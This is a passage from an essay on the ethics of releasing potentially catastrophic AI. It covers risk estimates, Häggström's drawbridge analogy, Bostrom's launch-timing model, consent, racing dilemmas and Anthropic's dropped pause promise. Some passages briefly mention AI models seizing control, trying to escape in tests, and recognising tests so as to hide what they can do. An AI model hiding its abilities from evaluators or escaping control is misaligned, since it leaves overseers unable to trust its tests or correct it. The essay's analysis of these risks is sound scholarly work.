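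Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, Paul Christiano at 46%, Yudkowsky at over 95% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, and says other researchers are effectively at zero. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano has since said he sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

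These are mostly estimates of whether humanity will survive, and someone can be optimistic about that without thinking alignment is easy. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish four ways in which people might survive:

- *technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- *cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research
- *alignment*: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity
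- *oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity

Humanity is safe if any of the four routes to safety works. Suppose one expert thinks each has an even chance of working if the ones before it fail. She would estimate the risk at 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Another expert is 94% sure of a technical plateau but thinks the other three routes, including alignment, are hopeless. His estimate is also about 6%, even though he gives alignment no chance and she gives it an even one.

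Researchers disagree about alignment itself too. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the size of the problem "ridiculously overblown", in a post cited by *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states the opposite view in its title. In comments summarised in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, several doubted that current methods were enough to deal with AI that pursues its own goals, and one expected them to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the difficulty of shutting down an AI system supports the traditional arguments for existential risk, but it also finds that some proposed solutions carry a high "safety tax", making systems less useful.

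Much of this disagreement is about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Optimists expect failures to stay small enough to study and correct. Pessimists worry that developers will use a misaligned model to build its successor, and that the model could pass on its goals. Developers could then lose control because of one unnoticed mistake, even if no single model was powerful enough to take it.

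More opinions may not help. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026). Estimates from AI systems vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave 241 models the researchers' survey question, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

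### The example with a range of probabilities

Here is the earlier example again, with the same costs but four different views of how hard alignment is. The percentages are invented to cover most of the range of expert opinion.

| View of alignment | Risk if released now | Risk after a year | Blame for not delaying | Blame for not abandoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
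| Hard | 10% | 4% | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Very hard | 50% | 30% | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Hopeless with present methods | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.190 |

The degree of blame is the higher figure in each row, so it ranges from 0.004 to 0.190, almost a fiftyfold difference. On the first three views, the developer's main fault was failing to delay, but on the last, delay would have achieved nothing and the fault was failing to abandon the system.

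Averaging the four views doesn't solve the problem, because experts also disagree about how much weight each view deserves. The estimated risk of releasing now is 39% with equal weights, but about 20% if the most pessimistic view is left out.

Expert disagreement about the odds gives a developer a partial defence for acting on an estimate that some experts share. A developer that honestly estimates the risk at 10% is not to blame just because the true figure turns out to have been 30%. But the disagreement is also a reason not to be confident in the lowest estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A developer can't dismiss a view that common as too eccentric to consider. If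 any estimate with some expert support were good enough, a developer could always choose the most convenient one.

Uncertainty can also give a developer more to do, because it makes finding out more valuable. A developer that doesn't know which row of the table applies to it should run the studies most likely to show which one does before it takes a step it can't reverse. The company that built the system is usually best placed to run them.

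The objection to a duty to investigate is that the investigation may never settle anything, or may itself be dangerous. If evidence from weak models doesn't apply to powerful ones, a developer could say that the duty requires it to build a powerful model to find out whether building one is safe. To avoid this, the duty has to apply separately to each increase in power, so that the developer learns what it can from the systems it has before building a stronger one. When it has run out of useful studies, it still has to decide what to do about the remaining uncertainty.

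A developer could guard against the worst case by following a rule such as maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Judged by risk alone, the worst case is a 95% chance of disaster whether the developer releases the system now or in a year. Abandoning the system carries no such risk, so maximin favours abandoning it. Holly Smith describes a doctor who must choose among three treatments without knowing how likely any of them is to go wrong. At worst, the patient would lose the use of a foot, the left hand or the right hand, depending on the treatment. With nothing else to go on, risking the foot seems sensible. Mason suggests that maximin may sometimes be the more moral rule, for instance when the risks fall mainly on one group of people.

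Smith adds a colleague who knows more than Harry and tells him that the treatment that risks the foot is not the best choice on the evidence. The precaution could be a mistake, because the foot might be far more likely to be harmed. Maximin ignores probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster counts as much as an even chance. It also gives no clear answer if abandoning the system could end in disaster too, say because a careless rival builds one instead. A year's delay is a milder precaution that avoids some of these problems, because it leaves the risk the same or lower in every row of the table. People who disagree about the odds could therefore agree that delay is at least as safe, and argue only about whether it is worthwhile. But they would also have to agree that the delay wouldn't help a more dangerous competitor.

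The remaining response is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly ask people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity will survive, instead of just criticising stories about its destruction. A developer that is trying to build extremely powerful AI can't rely on its own progress stalling, so it needs alignment or oversight to work. To reduce the risk to 1%, it might need a 90% chance that alignment works, and a 90% chance that oversight would catch the system if alignment failed. Anthropic would struggle to show this for superintelligence, since Hubinger admits that the company does not yet have a plan.

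Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that nobody could reasonably be confident enough to rule out a significant risk. Their argument against oversight is that even small risks add up over time. But they are asking whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and it would be unfair to make a company prove that it will before releasing its next model. No one can prove that a new technology is safe before anyone uses it, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban. And if Gold is right that the probabilities have no record behind them, a developer could meet a numerical target by producing a favourable estimate.

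A workable burden of proof would require evidence that outsiders can check, such as how often a model tried to escape in tests and whether the tests could have caught it. The burden would be stricter for more powerful systems, though how much remaining risk a company may expose people to without their agreement is a separate question. Developers would have to meet this burden before releasing a system, but anyone who blames a developer would still have to show that it released the system without the required evidence. That would be easy to show in Cedar's case, because Cedar has no results for the tests it skipped.

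## Whether taking on the risk is itself wrong

Alder and Birch took every precaution available, but neither could rule out a flaw that its tests had missed. If the remaining risk was too large to impose on hospitals and patients, their care doesn't excuse them, because they were wrong to release at all.

### Failing at the impossible

The principle that "ought" implies "can", usually attributed to Kant, seems to excuse a developer for failing to align a superintelligent system if no method would have worked.

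But the developer may have had a different duty, which was to align the system or not build it. A developer may have no way to control a superintelligent system once it is running, but it could have fulfilled this duty by not building it. Similarly, a pilot who can't fly through a storm may have no way to save her passengers once she is in it, but she can choose not to take off.

The argument against the developer works even if alignment is merely difficult, because it needs only two premises, that failure would be disastrous and that the developer can't make failure unlikely enough. The developer therefore can't rebut it just by saying that it doesn't know alignment is impossible. It can add that people often start things they may not be able to finish, and that medicine would have made no progress if researchers had waited for proof that a cure existed. But a researcher who fails to find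 a cure usually leaves patients no worse off.

Nobody can live without endangering others slightly, so, because "ought implies can", critics can't demand that developers impose no risk at all. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street could set off a global catastrophe. Wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, led to the First World War. Critics therefore have to explain how building superintelligence differs from crossing a street.

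### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest family members. A drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Someone with 40 years left to live would give up nearly five months of life expectancy to save five minutes.

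He compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. He thought there was some chance that the model would be able and inclined to seize control of the world. In his view, three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has: nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from GPT-5, far more was at stake on both sides, and Altman had not asked the people whose lives he might be risking.

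The second difference is less clear-cut than the others. The driver's offer is absurd mainly because the passengers would gain so little. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, they might tell the driver to make the jump. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the benefits of advanced AI are closer to saving five minutes or to getting a dying passenger to the hospital.

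Häggström finds one precedent for a gamble with everyone's lives. Before the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether it could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them reported that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 reminds him of that statement. It concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, but that the risks needed further research.

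The physicists' report is dated 1946, after the test, so it is an imperfect guide to what they believed beforehand. In *Principles for the AGI race*, however, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders says he thinks their calculations had settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt, and that he could imagine accepting the test on that basis. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. He expects AI developers to have much weaker evidence than nuclear physics provided. People who disagree about Trinity can therefore still agree that AI developers do not meet the standard it sets.

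### Expected deaths and the 2% threshold

One way to set a limit is to count expected deaths. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is a lot for a single product. But Häggström isn't willing to call such a release wrong based on this calculation alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can produce absurd results, a problem familiar from Pascal's argument for believing in God. If the calculation includes the 10¹⁶ people who, on one cautious estimate, could live on Earth in the future, the expected number of deaths from the same risk is ten billion. With much larger estimates of the future population, even crossing the street would seem terribly wrong.

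These doubts matter less for the risks developers talk about. Amodei's lower figure of 10% implies 800 million expected deaths among people alive now, and a one-in-ten chance is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascalian arguments. Häggström declines to name the highest risk he would accept, but puts it far below the present risk, which he thinks is at least 10%. He says that before deployment, developers should have to show that the risk is small.

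In February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named a limit on the risk he would accept. *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and Aaronson wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström treats this as the risk Aaronson would accept from AI development in general, which is a broader claim. On either reading, the figure describes only Aaronson's own tolerance for risk, and he would still need a reason to impose that risk on everyone else.

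A limit on the risk of each release also allows the total risk to grow. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is just over 50% after 34 releases and about 49% after 35.

| Releases | Chance of survival at 2% each | Chance of survival at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.0% |
| 35 | 49% | 96.6% |
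| 100 | 13% | 90.5% |

Even the one-in-a-thousand risk that Saunders thought too high for Trinity adds up to more than 3% over 35 releases.

Assuming that the risks are independent may overstate the total. If the 2% represents doubt about a safety method that all the systems share, the method may work for all of them or none, and the total could stay close to 2%. But people worry about releases of increasingly powerful models, each of which may bring new dangers.

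To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 independent releases, each would have to carry a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The companies would also have to share the 2%, so if OpenAI used all of it on one model, Anthropic and Google could release nothing dangerous. A company therefore can't work out whether it is within the limit by looking only at its own products.

### Asking everyone

The taxi driver at least asked his passengers, as doctors ask their patients. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't stop other patients from having theirs, but nobody can opt out of human extinction in this way. Häggström points out that if every person had a veto, one objector could block any project that affects everyone, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent if people have no veto, because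 such a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Häggström concludes that the medical model doesn't fit, but that companies still need democratic consent. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who understood it, and he thinks neither exists. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

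Elections are national, so American voters could authorise an American company to take the risk, but they could not consent for the billions of people elsewhere who would share it. A majority also cannot consent for the minority. When a democracy imposes a risk that some people voted against, such as a power station near their homes, they can keep campaigning and perhaps close the station after the next election. Nobody could reverse an extinction, so a majority has less authority to risk one.

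When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson asks in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. This is a fair reply to complaints about upheaval, such as lost jobs, but a weaker one to complaints about extinction. Cars killed many people, but society could respond with speed limits and seat belts, whereas nobody would be left to make such corrections after extinction.

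A company can't organise a world referendum, so it has no duty to hold one. But it can publish its estimates of the risk, ask governments to set a limit, and hold back the most dangerous systems until they do.

### Principles for high-risk decisions

Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, proposes standards a company could apply now. He calls a decision high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that one of the options could lead to disaster. His first principle for these decisions is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible, which at a minimum means involving people with no conflict of interest. He doesn't think the engineers who made a system safe can fill this role, because people who have put years into something find it hard to think critically about its dangers.

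Saunders's experience at OpenAI shows why authority matters. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models, didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it rated "Critical", the highest risk level. A senior executive wondered aloud whether the company might sometimes want to. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI committed to reducing such risks before release. But the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the safety advisers.

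The second principle is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. If the estimated benefits are only 1.1 times the harms, a small error could mean that the harms are actually greater. Benefits ten times the harms might be enough if the people making the estimate are confident that they haven't made tenfold errors. They should examine benefits as rigorously as risks, include harms to the rest of society, and have independent reviewers check the work.

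Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof ranks highest, followed by a theory good enough to calculate the risk precisely, but he expects neither for AI. An argument for safety that scientists broadly accept, supported by tests, comes next. Below that is extensive testing that looks for dangerous abilities and finds none, which is the evidence Birch had. Patching a dangerous behaviour without understanding it ranks much lower. "Vibes" come last, and Cedar had little more than those.

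Häggström objects to relying on tests for three reasons. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and staff have to run a model to test it, which exposes them to it before they know whether it is safe. If he is right, Birch's tests might justify releasing a system that could damage a hospital's computers but not one that could kill everyone.

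### The case for going ahead

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent years warning about the danger of superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that large risks may be worth taking. About 170,000 people die every day. An aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so people it could have saved would die during a delay. Bostrom thinks building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

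His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect another 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

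Developers can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting makes a failed launch less likely, but people die of other causes in the meantime. To match the 40 years people have left on average, the model assumes that one in 40 dies each year. The actual figure is nearer one in 130, so the model overstates the deaths during a short wait. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that they should launch once the risk falls to

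(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the assumed death rate before launch (1/40 a year), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). These are the results for a system that starts with a 50% risk:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 50% |
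|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is fast, it is soon finished, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement.

Bostrom adds complications that change the timing but not the overall pattern. Diminishing returns to extra years of life favour a later launch, while giving priority to people who are worse off favours an earlier one, since the old and sick are less likely to survive a delay. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the real system to study. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then, in many cases, pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

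Pauses can also backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Computing power could build up during a pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. Aaronson points to the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt sure they were saving the world but, he thinks, made it more dependent on fossil fuels. Even a well-run pause leaves people exposed to existing systems. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause is worthwhile only if research during that month reduces the danger from later development by more than the waiting adds.

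If this case succeeds, a developer could knowingly take a large risk without being reckless, for the same reason a surgeon can. It also shows that refusing to build superintelligence could lead to deaths, a possibility that isn't in the taxi story.

### What the calculation leaves out

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later, which in his earlier work was the main reason to fear it. He says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. According to an online note introducing the paper, he had planned to analyse the question with the aim of minimising existential risk, but set this aside for future work that "might never get done". Häggström thinks a disclaimer isn't enough, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

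The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whose perspective one takes. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, because waiting exposes it to other dangers, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept more. A few per cent is far below 97%, but still well above the limit Saunders suggested for Trinity.

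A calculation based only on average life expectancy also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die. Hardly anyone would let a company kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's defenders can answer that killing people outright is worse than running a risk everyone shares. That seems right, but then life expectancy isn't all that matters, and permission may matter too.

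Bostrom compares the decision to launch AI to a heart patient's decision about whether to have an operation. But a developer would be operating on eight billion patients, and Häggström complains that the paper doesn't mention their consent. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. This guess isn't based on a survey, but if it is right, launching at a much higher risk would be paternalism on an extraordinary scale.

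The patients' interests also conflict. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with eight years left to live should favor launching once the risk is below about 54%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is below about 13%. Launching at 30% would suit the first person but expose the second to more than twice the risk they should accept. A surgeon can treat these two patients at different times, but an AI launch affects everyone at once.

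The promised benefit is also uncertain. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that general intelligence endangers the species that has it, so even a well-aligned system would carry existential risk. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. How long a species survives is a weak guide to how long individual people would live, and an aligned superintelligence might be good at preventing such disasters. But the 97% figure assumes that a successful launch leads to centuries of safety, and nobody has shown that it would.

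Bostrom's argument is strongest against people who assume delay does no harm, and weaker as a defence of what companies do now. It rests on the lives that superintelligence could save, so it can't justify risks taken for an ordinary product. A company that relies on the argument should also be ready to pause when it reaches the critical stage, even if a rival is close behind.

### When nothing goes wrong

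Imagine that the taxi driver doesn't ask. His passengers are asleep when he jumps the bridge, the car lands safely, and they never find out. He has acted badly, but they are unhurt and five minutes early, so it is less obvious that he has wronged them.

The driver left his passengers no worse off, but he seems to have wronged them by risking their lives without permission. Had they woken in mid-air, they would have had every right to be furious, and that right doesn't seem to depend on how the car lands. Williams's trustee, who gambles with children's money and wins, wrongs the children in the same way. On this view, Cedar wronged the hospitals and patients it endangered, although its system never hurt them.

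People who drive to work also endanger strangers without asking, but this explanation doesn't condemn them, because drivers accept similar risks from one another and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Nobody has accepted the risk from drivers who jump drawbridges. AI developers can also say that everyone will share the benefits of their work, but the public has not agreed to the terms and doesn't impose any comparable risk on them in return.

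The Trinity test is a harder case because physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so nobody was ever in danger of that. GPT-5, which OpenAI released, may likewise never have been able to seize control of anything. The decision-makers can still be to blame if they went ahead without good enough grounds, because blame depends on what they had reason to believe. It is less clear that they wronged anyone. It is hard to say what a farmer in 1945 lost through a danger that existed only in the physicists' estimates, except perhaps a say in whether to take the chance.

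People who have escaped a real danger have no injury to be compensated for, but they can still demand an explanation from the company that endangered them and a say before it takes another risk.

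## Rival developers, company staff and the division of blame

A company that has to explain why it endangered people may answer that a less careful rival would have endangered them more. This replaceability defence goes as follows:

- If we stop, a rival will build a similar system.
- The rival's system will be at least as dangerous as ours.
- Nobody will therefore be safer if we stop, and people may be in more danger.
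- Building a dangerous system is wrong only if stopping would make people safer.
- We therefore do nothing wrong by building ours.

Evidence can support or undermine the predictions about the rival, but the claim about what is wrong is a moral one, which philosophers debated long before anyone used it to defend AI companies.

### George and the bandits

In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a family to support who is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who lacks his scruples and will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams doubted that this could be right. He thought people have a special responsibility for what they do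 themselves, but the utilitarian view treats George's own work on weapons as no more his concern than the other chemist's.

George has a better case than an AI company in one respect, because he could do some good just by working slowly, while an AI company that works slowly soon loses its influence. To keep a careless rival from setting the pace, the company has to keep its systems about as powerful as anyone's.

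Jonathan Glover was more willing than Williams to judge acts by their results, but in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he argued that people who use this excuse often count the results too narrowly. They may overlook, for instance, how their choice influences other people's. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice what any one bandit has taken, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover thought each bandit was still responsible for his share of the harm.

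### Compared with what?

Suppose a company's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if the company stopped, a rival would replace it with a system that carries a 12% risk. By continuing, the company seems to lower the risk by two percentage points and so save, in expectation, 160 million of the eight billion people alive.

But suppose the risk would have been only 8% if the company had never entered the field. Its arrival attracted investors, taught competitors what was possible and made everyone hurry. The company has added two percentage points to the risk compared with that world.

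| The company's 10% compared with | Risk in that case | Effect of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving now | 12% | Saves 2 points |
| Never having entered | 8% | Adds 2 points |

Both rows are correct because they apply to different decisions. The company should use the 12% figure when deciding whether to leave. Its critics should use the 8% figure when judging whether it was right to enter, as long as the founders could have foreseen the effect. Similarly, someone who drives friends up a mountain road in a snowstorm may be right to keep driving if the only other driver is drunk, but he is still to blame for setting out.

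The choice of comparison also changes the result of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. It assigns the company no blame for failing to leave, but 0.02 for having entered, before any discount for cost. The company also can't take much credit for keeping the risk two points lower by staying, since the risk without it was 8% before it entered and would be 12% if it left now.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's founders believed the company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist, and that its record supports this strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can adopt. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice.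 Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad exchange because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei acknowledges.

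Some of the evidence about entry concerns Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language model as fast as possible, though not to release it immediately, in order to get ahead of less careful developers. Hao concludes that other companies and investors did not invest in this approach without reservation until OpenAI released ChatGPT. If so, no rival was about to do the same thing at the time, and OpenAI's effort to stay ahead helped to create several rivals. But Google had invented the transformer, the design on which these models depend, and might have scaled it up a few years later. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had held back, so the 8% figure will always be harder to check than the 12% figure.

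In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. If so, a company that brought those capabilities forward by a year or two would have a large added risk to offset. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That makes early acceleration less harmful to research, but it still leaves governments and the public with less time to prepare.

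### When every company says it

If two companies each say that their own system carries a 10% risk and the other's would carry 12%, at least one of them is wrong. People tend to trust their colleagues and suspect their competitors, so some companies will mistakenly defend themselves by saying that a rival's system would be riskier, even if all of them are sincere.

A group of companies can also make everyone worse off by following the defence, even if none is mistaken about its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this problem for two countries that each want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every intellectual task. The table shows how good each result would be for each side, according to people who favour racing. Only the order of the numbers matters.

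| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 0. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both race, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

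Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers overstate what a country gains by racing alone. A country that hurries has less time for safety research, and it could lose control of its own system or provoke a rival into a preventive war. Being first may not bring lasting dominance either. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, each side does better by holding back unless it thinks the other is likely to race.

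This undermines the defence's prediction about rivals, because one side's conduct affects the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. But there are more companies than superpowers, and one determined company is enough to spoil an agreement among the rest.

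### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's original policy on dangerous capabilities, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to pause training temporarily if its models became more powerful than its safety procedures could handle. The company dropped this promise in February 2026, in an update that Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund call the policy's most significant yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

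Anthropic makes the replaceability defence in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the stricter set alone, but has promised to follow it when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

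Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. It could have kept the promise and added an exception, with a public test for when a rival was dangerous enough to trigger it. Critics could then have checked whether the exception applied, rather than having to trust Anthropic's judgement of its competitors. In the company's favour, it is better to admit that it might not pause than to make a promise it would break.

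In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about pauses in general. In a statement quoted by Dawn, it said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than an agreement among several. This argument is most convincing when rivals are close behind, since a company with a year's lead could pause for several months and still be in front.

### What the defence requires of those who use it

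If a company builds dangerous systems only because others would build them anyway, its reasoning implies that it ought to stop if the others would stop too. It should at least offer to stop if every other developer does. Suppose such an agreement would cut the risk in the example to 3%. The company loses nothing if the others refuse, so its own argument gives it no excuse not to make the offer.

Pausing before anyone else has agreed is a gamble. If the others follow, the risk falls from 10% to 3%, and if they don't, it rises to 12%. With a probability *p* that they follow, the risk is

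3*p* + 12(1 − *p*) per cent,

which is below 10% if *p* is more than two-ninths, or about 22%. A company therefore doesn't have to be confident that others will follow. It does need a serious estimate of the chance, and this is what critics say is missing. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an online reply to the June statement, objects that Anthropic ignores many of the effects its pause might have. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving only his own opinion, has described two possible reactions. The public and other companies might take an announcement of danger seriously and create the political will for regulation, or they might laugh and carry on.

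In his September essay, Amodei seeks an agreement without pausing first. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to only one step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, but it is useful because no rival will trust an agreement that nobody can verify.

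Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Each of the two leading companies has now heard the other say that it wants to slow down, so neither can defend going on by citing the other unless it has tried to reach an agreement. However, Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

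The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and thinks no slowdown should let China overtake the United States. It is reasonable to want both an agreement and a lead while no agreement exists. But a country is less likely to cooperate with people who are trying to keep it behind, and if it refuses, they are partly responsible. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed rather than slow down.

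Even someone who uses the defence sincerely can excuse only what competition makes necessary. Competition did not force Anthropic to leave its test environments connected to the internet, for example. The defence also fails if the company stops being safer than whoever would replace it, so the company has to keep checking that it is still safer, preferably with help from outsiders.

### Many hands

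It is often hard to say who in a company is to blame for what it does. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that nobody may seem responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, later described the same problem in software, where one programmer's code depends on the work of many others.

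Nissenbaum thought people should keep accountability separate from liability to pay. Several people can share the cost of compensating a patient, and each pays less if there are more of them, but blame isn't divided this way. If two managers at Cedar approve a release they both know is reckless, the second approval doesn't halve the blame each deserves.

Each employee's part in a disaster can still look tiny. Suppose a company adds two percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would kill eight billion people. If 5,000 employees contribute equally, each adds 0.0004 of a point, which nobody could detect but which amounts to 32,000 expected deaths. Like Glover's bandits, the employees can't make the harm disappear by dividing it up. Their actual contributions are far from equal, and an engineer who resigns may be replaceable, so 32,000 is not the number of lives she would save by leaving.

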